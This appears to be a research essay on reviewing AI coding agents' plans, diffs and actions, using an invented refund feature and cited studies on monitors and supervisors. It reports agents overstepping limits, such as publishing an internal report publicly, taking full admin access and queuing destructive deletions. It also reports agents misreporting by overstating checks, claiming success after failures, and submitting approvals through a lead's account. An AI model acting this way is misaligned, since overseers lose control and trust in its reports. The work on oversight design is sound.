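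That isn't necessarily a fault, since developers are unlikely to want a list of every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that the further an agent's actions moved from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the actions, even though summaries didn't generally resemble the plan more. A developer who checks the summary against the plan may therefore find the best match when the summary is least accurate. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, so they can't say how often a summary left out something important.

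An agent may also have more than one plan to check its work against. In 535 sessions in their data, the agent wrote both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose, and the two had little in common. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans came after the agent had read some code and covered only the next few steps. If a person approves the task list, the agent may later be working from a prose plan that nobody has approved.

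### What a reviewer can infer from an approved plan

A reviewer can be fairly confident that the agent will attempt the central work in an approved plan. *From Plan to Action* found that agents consistently read and edited the code, and that the steps they skipped were mostly tests. Reviewers therefore need to check separately that the agent carried out the testing steps, especially if they approved the plan because it included them.

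Approval gives much less reason to assume that the agent will do nothing outside the plan. A list of off-limits files and actions makes the assumption safer, but the agent may still ignore the list unless the tool enforces it. A plan could also be deliberately misleading, and a reviewer could not tell this from its text alone.

The approved plan is still useful after the agent has finished, because it gives the reviewer specific things to look for. Suppose the reviewer of the billing plan noticed that the agent planned to copy a staff-only endpoint and added a step to check who is making each request. The diff should contain that check, and finding it takes a minute or two.

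## Which errors show in a plan and which only in the changes

No experiment has yet presented people with the same errors in both plans and diffs, but part of the question can be answered without one. If an agent could write exactly the same plan before a correct change and a faulty one, someone who reads only the plan cannot tell which change will follow, however carefully they read.

Suppose a plan includes the step "send the refund to the payment company". The agent could carry it out with either of these lines:

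`payments.refund(paymentId, amount);`

`payments.refund(paymentId, amount * 100);`

If the billing service stores amounts in dollars and the payment company expects cents, the second line is right and the first refunds 20 cents to a customer who should get $20. Both lines fit the step, so a reader who rejected the plan to prevent the mistake would also reject the plan for the correct code. The reader could ask the agent to add the unit to the plan, but only if they already suspected a problem.

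Agents sometimes follow the same plan with different actions. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps and write down what they intend to do before each tap or swipe. One agent wrote that it would swipe down and then swiped up. The researchers also took 23 cases in which a model had written a correct intention but then tried to open an app instead of carrying it out. When they gave the model the same screen and intention again, it chose the expected action in 13. This was a small model planning one action at a time, so the rate doesn't carry over to coding agents. But the intentions were identical both times, so reading them could not have shown which actions would go wrong.

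### What a catch requires

An error that passes this test can still get through. Reviewing the plan keeps an error out of the software only if all of these are true:

- The plan contains the error, so a correct change would have come with a different plan.
- The reader knows enough to recognise it.
- The reader notices it.
- The agent follows the corrected plan.

Most people in the study of everyday tasks trusted the faulty currency plan, and agents in *From Plan to Action* often departed from their plans.

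### An invented example: adding refunds

Suppose someone gives an agent this request: "Let support staff refund all or part of a payment to the card the customer used. A manager has to approve any refund over $500. Email the customer when the refund goes through." A sound plan might have six steps:

1. Create a database table that records each refund, with its payment, amount, date and the person who issued it.
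2. Check that a refund is no larger than what remains of the payment.
3. Hold refunds over $500 until a manager approves them.
4. Send refunds through the payment company to the customer's original card.
5. Email the customer once the payment company confirms the refund.
6. Write tests for full, partial and rejected refunds, and run the existing tests.

The table lists ten errors the agent could make and what each would look like to someone reading the plan:

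| Error | What the plan would look like | Where the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds become credit on the customer's account | Step 4 names the account instead of the card | In the plan |
| Large refunds don't need a manager's approval | Step 3 is missing | In the plan |
| The database marks a payment only as "refunded" or "not refunded", so it can't record partial refunds | Step 1 describes this marker | In the plan |
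| The customer gets an email before the refund goes through | Step 5 comes before step 4 | In the plan |
| The agent rewrites old payment records to fit the new table | No different, unless it must list changes to existing data | In the plan, if the plan must include it |
| The billing service gets an access key that can also send payments | No different, unless it must list permissions | In the plan, if the plan must include it |
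| The agent installs an abandoned software package to convert currencies | No different, unless it must list new packages | In the plan, if the plan must include it |
| Refunds under $500 need approval, and larger ones don't | No different | In the diff or when the code runs |
| The code sends dollars when the payment company expects cents | No different | In the diff or when the code runs |
| Two people can refund the same money at the same moment | No different | In the diff or when the code runs |

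A plan can also reveal needless work, such as an extra step to build a page of refund charts.

Whether an error shows in the plan depends on how much detail the plan includes. If the plan listed the unit for every amount, a reader could catch an agent that intended to send dollars instead of cents. But an agent that intended to send cents could still forget to convert the amount, and that mistake would show only in the code.

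### Errors in the plan itself

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of errors in agents' plans. In the main part of the benchmark, models wrote a complete plan for each of 1,109 tasks before acting. An AI judge compared each plan with the task and with one known solution, and could mark several errors in the same plan.

The table gives the benchmark's six categories, with invented examples from the refund task. GPT-5 had the highest share of correct plans, at 74.5%.

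| Category | Meaning | Refund example | GPT-5's plans with this error | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misunderstanding | Misreads what the user basically wants | Credits the customer's account | 0.3% | 0.3–7.8% |
| Incomplete task | Leaves out part of the task | Has no step for emailing the customer | 2.9% | 2.9–47.9% |
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit requirement | Lets staff issue large refunds alone | 16.4% | 16.4–50.0% |
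| Logic error | Puts steps in an impossible order or misses a prerequisite | Emails the customer too early | 6.3% | 6.3–45.1% |
| Tool misuse | Misunderstands what a tool does | Tries to cancel a payment that has already gone through | 2.3% | 2.3–25.6% |
| Hallucination | Relies on a tool or fact that doesn't exist | Uses an approval system the company doesn't have | 3.8% | 2.7–32.8% |

All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents probably make fewer of these errors, and the differences between categories are more useful than the rates. GPT-5 almost never misunderstood the basic goal, but about one in six of its plans broke an explicit requirement. A person who confirms only that the refund plan adds refunds has checked for the rarest error. To notice that the manager's approval is missing, they need to compare the plan with each requirement in the request.

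The benchmark also tested whether models notice missing information. The researchers rewrote some tasks to depend on something nobody had supplied, such as a code from an employee handbook. The models should have refused to plan these tasks, but they refused only 6% to 65% of the time, depending on the model. They were better at noticing contradictory requirements, refusing 60% to 80% of those tasks. If a model fills a gap with a guess and the guess appears in the plan, the person who wrote the request has a good chance of catching it. For example, a product manager who never set a limit for approvals would probably question a plan that included one.

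These results don't transfer directly to people approving coding plans. The benchmark's plans listed each tool call and the values it would use, which is more detail than most coding plans contain. The judge could also compare plans with a known solution, which a person approving one usually can't do. And the benchmark tested whether a plan would work, so it provides little evidence about needless steps or a design that works now but will be hard to change.

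In a further test, Sun and colleagues had three models carry out their plans with and without one round of criticism from another model. Criticism improved all three models' results, but it improved their plans much more. On a set of customer-service tasks, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that were correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, while its average task score rose only from 0.62 to 0.69 out of 1. The model must often have succeeded despite a faulty plan, and it still failed a fair number of tasks after most of its plans were correct.

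### How many failures start in the plan

Studies of failed runs suggest that a wrong plan is a fairly uncommon cause of failure. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) classified 570 errors that experts had found in a research agent's work. Only 31 (5%) concerned the quality of the plan, while 197 (35%) involved choosing an unsuitable tool, 126 (22%) departing from the plan, and 257 (45%) using a tool incorrectly or misreading its results. An error could belong to more than one type.

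*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first error that each of 170 failed runs did not recover from. Its percentages imply that the agent misunderstood the user and made the wrong plan in 13 runs (8%). The agent failed to follow its instructions or a correct plan in 41 (24%), misread a tool's output in 52 (31%), and didn't have enough information from the user in 21 (12%).

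Both studies probably understate how often plans go wrong at work. Most of the tasks came from benchmarks, which have to be clear enough for researchers to grade the answers. People often give coding agents vaguer requests, which leave more room to plan the wrong thing. Jia and colleagues also counted the choice of unsuitable tools separately from planning errors, though a detailed plan could reveal some of those choices. Few of the tasks involved writing software, so the exact shares may not apply to coding agents.

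### Errors that show only if the plan must include them

The sound refund plan doesn't mention access keys. An agent following it could use either a key that can only issue refunds or one that can send money anywhere. If every plan had to list the permissions the agent will use, a reader could see when the agent intends to use the more powerful key and object.

The same applies to changes to existing data, new software packages, the files the agent will edit and the existing tests it expects to alter. These entries are often short, and a reader can judge some of them without following the code. Someone who sees "rewrite all payment records since 2019" in a plan for refunds can ask why without knowing how the database works.

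Unexpected edits are common enough to make a list of files useful. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine about 43,000 sessions with coding agents at Meta, and found unrequested changes, such as edits to unrelated files, in 6.6% of sessions and failures to follow the user's instructions in 16%. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, made unrequested changes in 5.2% of sessions, compared with 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

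The reader can object to files on the list before work begins, and check the diff against it afterwards.

Agents can't always complete such lists while planning. An agent may learn that it needs another package only when its first attempt fails. The list protects the reviewer only if the agent has to check with the reviewer before adding to it.

Changes to tests are harder to judge from a plan. Suppose the refund code breaks an existing test that checks a customer's balance. The plan might include "update the balance test", which could mean correcting an outdated figure or removing the check that failed. A reader can ask why the test needs to change, but has to see the diff to know whether the new version checks less than the old one.

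### Errors that show only in the code

Nothing in the refund plan reveals the reversed approval rule, the wrong unit or the simultaneous refunds. The reversed rule might look like this in the code:

`if (refund.amount < 500) await managerApproval(refund);`

This line contradicts step 3 of the plan, so someone who reads the diff alongside the plan could spot the problem. A test that tries to refund $600 could also expose it.

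The plan is much less useful for catching errors with simultaneous refunds. Suppose a customer paid $100 and two members of staff each refund $80 at the same moment. Both checks run before the database has recorded either refund, so both pass and the company pays out $160. Step 2 calls for checking how much of the payment remains but doesn't mention timing. A reviewer has to think of this case on their own, then see from the code that nothing prevents it.

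Coding agents often make errors even when the written description is good. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 software features to build in stages. Each stage came with a requirements document and a list of the exact names, inputs and error messages the code should use. On the first stage, the agents passed the hidden tests 62.7% of the time. Even the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, failed about one in six first stages.

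In 239 failures, the agent had started from sound code and tested every requirement, and its tests had passed. In 54% of these failures, the agent had written the wrong logic or misread the specification, and in 24% it had missed a case or built only part of what the stage required.

The researchers then took 60 such failures and looked for the first expectation that the code didn't meet. The specification stated that expectation in 34 of them and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the expectation depended on how the existing code worked. Someone reviewing the specification before work began would have found nothing to correct in the 34 cases, because it already described the right behaviour.

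These specifications were not the agents' own plans. If an agent misreads a requirement and repeats the misreading in its plan, a careful reader could catch it. But if the plan only restates the requirement correctly, the reader can't tell from it that the agent will get the code wrong.

Agents in the study also made simpler mistakes, such as leaving out a function that the tests expected or passing a function the wrong type of input. Mistakes like these, and calls to functions the agent has invented, usually surface as soon as the code runs, so reading a plan to find them would be a poor use of a person's time.

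### Errors that arise while the agent works

Some errors don't exist when the agent writes its plan, because they are responses to later events. Anthropic describes several that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

If Claude had written a plan for this task, it would probably have included the sensible step "upload the report to the internal drive". Claude would have had no reason to try the public site if that upload had worked. To prevent this by reviewing the plan, a reader would have had to ask what Claude would do if the upload failed, or add a rule that the report must stay inside the company.

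In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control over the company's cloud account. "Set up read-only billing access" would have been a correct step in a plan, but it wouldn't have shown which role Claude would choose. If the plan had to name the role, a reader who knew the company's cloud system could have caught the mistake, though other readers might not have recognized the name.

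During a long session, Claude also tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing system. It had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person had approved a plan in any of these sessions. None of the three actions would necessarily have appeared in a diff either, so catching them required checking the actions themselves.

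Small misunderstandings during the work can also ruin a sound plan. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents working through a command line. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to move into the project folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built every page in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's history.

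A false assumption like this was the most common cause of failure, at 31% of the failed runs. Neglecting an explicit requirement caused another 15%. The agents typically made the decisive error around the seventh step, and the first visible sign appeared around the sixteenth. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may check their assumptions more often.

A person reviewing the plan could catch some of these errors, because an agent that explores a project before writing its plan may make the false assumption before the review. But the reviewer can see the assumption only if the agent writes it down. For example, a plan to "build the site in the project folder" would have been correct even though the agent was in the wrong folder.

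### Errors that the diff hides

A diff shows only what the agent changed, so some errors can be harder to see there than in the plan. If the agent leaves out the manager's approval, the diff contains no faulty line about approval, and every function may work as intended. The reviewer has to remember the requirement and search several files to confirm that nothing implements it. In the plan, they would be looking for one missing step out of six.

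A wrong goal can also be hard to see in a diff, as with the billing endpoint that returned today's price plan. Code that credits the customer's account may work perfectly even if the person who made the request wanted something else. That person has a better chance to object if they see the word "credit" in a short plan.

A bug fix can pass the tests and still be incomplete. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examined 100 fixes by two agents, all of which had passed the tests. One of the researchers compared each fix with the project developers' own and found that 12 missed part of what the developers had intended. Someone who saw only the agent's diff and the test results would have had little sign of these omissions.

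An AI monitor had similar trouble when Zhao and colleagues asked it to detect failing runs from the agent's actions so far. When it was given only the task's name, it caught 3% of the failures caused by a neglected requirement. Adding the task's main requirements raised that to 22%, so it still missed most of them. A person looking for omissions in a plan also needs the requirements to compare it with.

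### How many errors remain

Four of the ten refund errors show in the plan. If one change contained all ten, a plan reader who noticed half of those four would miss eight errors, as in the earlier leverage example, and even one who noticed all four would miss six.

In the last two rows of the table, the plan must also list changes to existing data, permissions and new packages, which brings the number of visible errors to seven.

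| What happens | Errors visible in the plan | Errors removed, on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader notices half | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The reader notices half, but the agent ignores a quarter of the corrections | 4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| The reader notices all of them | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The plan includes more, and the reader notices half | 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| The plan includes more, and the reader notices all of them | 7 | 7 | 3 |

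Asking for more in the plan makes it longer, and people may read a longer plan less carefully. In this example, a reader who noticed only two of the seven errors in the longer plan (29%) would catch as many as one who noticed half of the four in the original plan.

The numbers are invented, and real changes seldom contain so many errors. The count also gives every error equal weight. Serious errors can occur whether or not they show in the plan. Sending credit instead of money, which shows in the plan, would defeat the purpose of the feature. The reversed approval rule, which doesn't, would let staff issue any refund over $500 on their own. In the records that Jia and colleagues classified, 10 of the 31 errors in plan quality had a high impact, compared with 93 of the 126 departures from the plan.

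## Review designs that the evidence supports

A reviewer who reads only the refund plan will miss at least three of the ten errors in the software, even if the plan is longer and they notice everything in it. The diff alone doesn't show emails the agent sent or data it deleted, and a reviewer reading it can overlook a missing step. The five designs below are proposals for dividing the review among the plan, the diff and the agent's actions. Most of the evidence for them comes from AI reviewers, simulated tasks or documents that people wrote, and no study tested all five together.

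### A short plan with required fields

Most plans list steps. Under this design the agent also fills in five fields, and the tool shows the plan to a person only once every field has an entry. For the refund feature, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The billing service stores amounts in dollars, and so does the payment company |
| Open choices | Can a manager approve a refund that they requested themselves? |
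| Files | The payments file, a new refunds file, one change to the database |
| Effects outside the files | Sends money, emails customers, needs a key that can only issue refunds |
| Tests of success | A $20 refund reaches the card as $20; a $600 refund waits for a manager; two $80 refunds of a $100 payment can't both go through |

The six steps of the refund plan look the same whether the agent is going to send dollars or cents. If the agent writes down which unit it assumes, someone who has used the payment company's service can correct a mistake. Listing the tests in the plan won't show a reader that the agent will reverse the approval rule, but it will show whether any test checks for that error.

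*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses a similar form for bug fixes. The agent has to give the cause of the bug with a file and line number, the proposed fix, the alternatives it ruled out, what could break, and every file it will touch. The alternatives are worth adding for larger tasks, because a list of steps doesn't show what else the agent considered.

Qiu and Gill didn't test the form separately from the rest of their method, so the case for required fields is mostly logical. If an entry would differ between a right change and a wrong one, the reader has something to object to. It is less certain that people would object. Evidence on prompts that ask readers to question an assumption is inconclusive. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people a list of an agent's requirements and assumptions, people found errors faster but didn't find more of them. Those participants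 saw the list after the agent had finished, though, whereas an answer given before the work starts can still change what the agent builds.

The fields take a few minutes to read if the whole plan stays within about a page. Their main weakness is that an agent can list only the assumptions it has noticed. If it never considers who can reach the billing endpoint it is copying, its list will omit that assumption but still look complete.

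### Two reviews with different questions

In this design, a person first compares the plan with the original request to decide whether it describes the right thing to build. Later, they compare the diff with both documents to check whether the code does what was intended.

Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and judged the finished work by how good the plan seemed. This replaces a long code review with a short check of the plan, but it misses cases where the agent departs from the plan or writes the wrong code for a correct step.

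Qiu and Gill's procedure keeps the two reviews apart, with AI models as the reviewers:

1. The main agent explores the project without editing it and writes a plan.
2. A reviewer model criticises the plan. A critic model then checks the criticism, asking whether each problem is real and whether the reviewer missed any. They exchange comments for up to five rounds, and the plan stays unchanged while they do.
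3. The main agent revises the plan and submits it again. A plan passes cleanly only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong on first reading and the critic agrees at once. To limit the cost, the plan goes through this cycle at most twice.
4. The main agent writes the code, and the reviewer and critic do the same with the diff.

On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.2% with this procedure and 71.6% without it. With it, the model solved 18 more problems, though part of that gap could be chance, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. A rival method, in which three models reviewed the diff independently and a fourth combined their reviews, solved 72.6%. Qiu and Gill never ran the plan review without the code review, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from reviewing the plan.

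One of their cases shows how reviewing a plan can do harm. The task was to add one option to a tool that writes tables. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent then added code to handle that situation and removed an existing setting, and its fix failed the tests. Working alone, the agent had passed with a smaller change. A person reviewing a plan should therefore also ask which parts are unnecessary.

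The two models could also agree for bad reasons. In a separate test on 100 real pull requests, the critic raised a real bug but dropped it after the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code. Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions to require each side to support its position with specific code. The score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for a single reviewer. Teams could similarly require people who dismiss an objection to point to the line of code that answers it.

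Stops for human approval work only if the tool enforces them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Dhruv et al., 2026) describes a workflow in which a stage can start only if the user invokes it and the previous document has the required status. It also cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. *AgentLens* (2026), a set of reviews of coding agents' work, reports lapses in 11 of 32 reviews, such as skipping a required stop or starting before approval. In 13 reviews, the agent had overstated its checks, for example by reporting success after a check had failed. Whoever reviews the diff should run the tests again instead of relying on the agent's report.

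This design takes more time than either review alone, because reviewing the plan doesn't shorten the diff. If an AI model does one of the reviews, it should start in a new session. Dhruv et al. cite an experiment in which a review in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the same session. Both reviews can still miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Small diffs and a list of everything outside the plan

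Under this design, the agent submits a diff after each step, or after a few closely related steps, and waits for review, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the code for all six steps of the refund feature at once. Files that handle money, permissions or stored data come first, because reviewers tend to pay most attention to the start of a diff.

The tool also compares what the agent did with what the plan allowed. For the refund feature, it might produce this list:

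- Edited the subscription endpoint, which isn't among the plan's files
- Installed a package for converting currencies
- Changed an existing test of customers' balances

Software can make most of this list without judgement, by comparing the project's files before and after the work and by reading the log of commands. Dhruv et al. studied seven projects whose workflow includes a check based on such lists. The list doesn't depend on the agent's own summary, which may leave something out. It also makes the plan's list of files worth writing, because the tool can compare the two.

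Some departures from a plan happen inside an approved file. Sun and colleagues, who built the AgentMonBench test for monitors, also had their monitor check whether changes of approach needed the user's approval. In one case, a program's fallback ran problems one at a time after a failure, which changed the random numbers each problem used. Codex didn't mention this when it worked without the monitor, but told the user and restored the original numbers when the monitor was added. This was one of five chosen cases, so it shows only that such a check can work.

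The evidence for small diffs is mixed. Reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes, but splitting a change in two didn't help them find more defects, though it did reduce false alarms. Splitting can also hide an error caused by how two steps interact. In the refund plan, step 1 creates the table of refunds and step 2 checks the remaining balance, and a reviewer has to consider both to see that two refunds could go through at the same moment. The last review should therefore include how the steps interact.

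Each handover also interrupts the reviewer, and the agent has to wait or risk building on a step that the reviewer then rejects. The list produces false alarms, because an agent may have a good reason to edit another file. It also can't detect incorrect code in a file the agent was expected to edit, and most of the errors that show only in the diff are of this kind.

### Stops before irreversible actions

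This design removes most permission prompts, such as those for edits to project files, which are easy to undo. It keeps the prompts that come before an action nobody can reverse, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or deleting a backup.

Sorting the actions is the hard part. Anthropic's Claude Code does some of this in auto mode by sending only riskier actions to a classifier. When a user switches to auto mode, it also drops any standing permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since such a permission could let an irreversible action bypass every check. A team could sort actions the same way but have a person decide on the few riskier ones.

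#### How often to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat deciding when users should check an agent's work as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the work. When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid all the later steps.

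The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. In one case its list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. If the agent stops for approval and shows only its own description, the person would not see this error. Before approving a refund, for example, the person needs to see the actual amount and account that the tool is about to send to the payment company.

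Zhou and colleagues then built a model for deciding when to check the agent's work. It multiplies the chances that each step is right to get the chance that all of them are. In their shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it completed the first four without an error in 59% of attempts and all eight in 34% (0.875⁸).

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 2 of eight. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds at 20 seconds each. If the person checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But every check also takes the person's time. For each possible set of checks, the model adds the time spent checking to the expected time spent finding, correcting and redoing mistakes, then picks the set with the lowest total.

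In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the extra checks. Nearly all of the time saved came from mistakes early in the task, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks cut the time by 2% for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

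In this experiment, the researchers simulated the agents and chose their errors, and the tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The only harm in the model was lost time. Someone checks after the agent acts, which is fine for a shopping basket but too late for a refund. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The experiment supports a few well-placed checks over one at the end, but it didn't test whether people notice a dangerous action before it happens.

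#### AI supervisors at the stops

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested stops of this kind with AI models as supervisors. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, a supervisor saw the work so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or, once per run, replace it with another.

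The five supervisors each watched 87 recorded runs, 62 of which had ended in failure. To score a replacement action, the researchers restored the system to the moment of the replacement and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its original one. If the agent succeeded four times with the new action and once with the original, the replacement earned 60 percentage points. The net score also subtracted five points for each interruption.

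| Supervisor | Rise in success on failing runs | Interruptions of the 25 successful runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 | 18.1 |

The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they were much worse at choosing an action that fixed the work. The high intervention rate is encouraging for a team that wants a model to call a person, who could then choose the action.

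A model's skill at explaining failures was a poor guide to its skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's changes raised success by 30.6 points when it watched 62 failing runs live, and by 45.2 points when it reviewed the same runs afterwards, knowing they had failed. Its live replacements came early and mostly made the agent read another document or order, so the agent still made the later decision and could repeat its mistake. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear gap. A team choosing a supervisor should test how well it intervenes during live runs.

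The supervisors' results look better than they would if failures were rarer, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. If only five runs in 100 were, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's detection and false alarm rates would flag nearly all five and about eight of the other 95. A person would then review about 13 runs, whereas approving every irreversible action would take about 1,700 decisions, since the runs averaged 17 such actions each. These figures are rough because the false alarm rate comes from only 25 runs in one simulated shop, and the agents ran on small models.

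Stops of this kind depend on someone recognising which actions are irreversible, and a script with a harmless name may delete data. They also don't catch wrong code in an ordinary edit, which reviewers have to catch in the diff.

### Whether more stops make people careless

Two reviews, several small diffs and a few compulsory stops could together require more approvals than a developer gives now. If people read each request less carefully as the number of requests grows, the extra approvals could make the work less safe.

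*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewer fatigue. A guard program decides which of 125 agent actions to refer to a person, who becomes more likely to miss a dangerous one as the referrals accumulate. In a model like this, referring more actions isn't always safer. But the fatigue is an assumption of the simulation. The best evidence from people is that Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, though that finding compares different testers rather than the same testers over time.

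Invented numbers help to show what fewer stops can achieve. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous, and that a stricter choice of stops leaves out one of the four:

| Stops | Dangerous actions among them | Share the person notices | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |

Asking for human approval less often makes review slightly worse unless reviewers become more attentive. For the change to help, they must notice over a third more of the problems in the plans they see. It isn't clear that asking less often would be enough to make them do so.

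What people are asked to review at each check may matter as much as the number of checks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people with more checks spent 38% less time on each, because each covered fewer steps, and 77% disagreed that the checks interrupted their work. However, six of the seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had much more reason to keep looking than they would with an agent that is usually right.

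The objection is therefore right about any team that adds these stops to its existing prompts, and the designs make sense only as a replacement for those prompts. For the refund feature, a developer might approve one plan, three or four diffs and one or two irreversible actions, and see no prompts for routine commands inside a sandbox. The team also needs some way to find out whether the developer still approves without reading.

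### Measuring the reviewers

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI companies should measure how reliably they catch problems in agents' work, especially how reliably human reviewers do, because AI monitors have gaps and sometimes fail. Less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review.

#### Planting known errors

A team can test a reviewer by adding errors to a copy of an agent's plan or diff, sending it for review as usual, and counting how many of the errors the reviewer reports. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands, none of which could run.

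The errors need to resemble those that get through in practice. Sun and colleagues' silent defects, which contradict the documents but pass the project's existing tests, would work well. To confirm that each defect is real, they also made a test that must pass on the original code and fail on the changed code. The reviewer never sees this test.

A small team will get only a rough estimate of its reviewers' detection rate from planted errors. If reviewers find eight of 20, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. People who know that someone is planting errors may also read more carefully than usual. The method takes time to prepare, and somebody has to make sure every planted error is removed afterwards. It also doesn't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

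#### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Researchers brought the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

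Suppose two people review the same diff without talking to each other. One finds 10 errors and the other finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second reviewer found five of the first one's 10, or half. If they also found half of all the errors, their eight are half of 16:

estimated total = (10 × 8) ÷ 5 = 16

Together they found 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 different errors, so about three remain unseen. The formula can be biased with so few errors. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives a total of (11 × 9) ÷ 6 − 1 = 15.5 errors, or between two and three unseen.

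The capture-recapture calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found the same underestimate in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. The estimate would be especially misleading if the reviewers were two copies of the same AI model. If they share blind spots and both find the same eight errors and no others, the estimate is that none remain, however many they both missed.

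The formula has a more basic problem with plans. It can count only errors that a reader had some chance of finding, which excludes any error the plan doesn't show. Take the refund change with all ten errors, four of which show in the plan. If two readers find two each, with one in common, the formula gives an estimate of (2 × 2) ÷ 1 = 4 errors. The readers have found three, so one remains. That is correct for the plan, but seven errors remain in the change, including the six that the plan doesn't show. A low estimate after a plan review therefore doesn't justify skipping the diff.

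The method has had mixed results even when every error is visible in the document. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were inaccurate and could be much too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more positive after simulating two-person inspections. They judged each formula partly by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting a document, and Chapman's did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A team with two reviewers could reasonably use the estimate to decide whether a diff needs another look, but not to report how many errors are left.

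A second reviewer roughly doubles the effort a review takes, but may still be worth adding. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment in which inspections by two people found significantly more defects than inspections by one, while inspections by four found only slightly more than inspections by two. But in the Chromium OS records, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether they caught security defects.

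### Dividing an hour of review

How much of this a task needs depends on what could go wrong. For each of three tasks, the table shows how a reviewer could divide one hour. The minutes are a judgement that no experiment has tested.

| Work | Text change | New feature | Production data migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the plan | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Read the list of anything outside the plan | 0 | 5 | 5 |
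| Read the diff | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Try the result | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Decide on irreversible actions | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Left for other work | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The text change rewords the message customers see when they cancel a subscription. A plan would be about as long as the diff, so the reviewer just reads the new words and checks them on the page. Any other change in the diff is obvious without a separate list. The 50 minutes left over could cover most of a second review of a riskier change.

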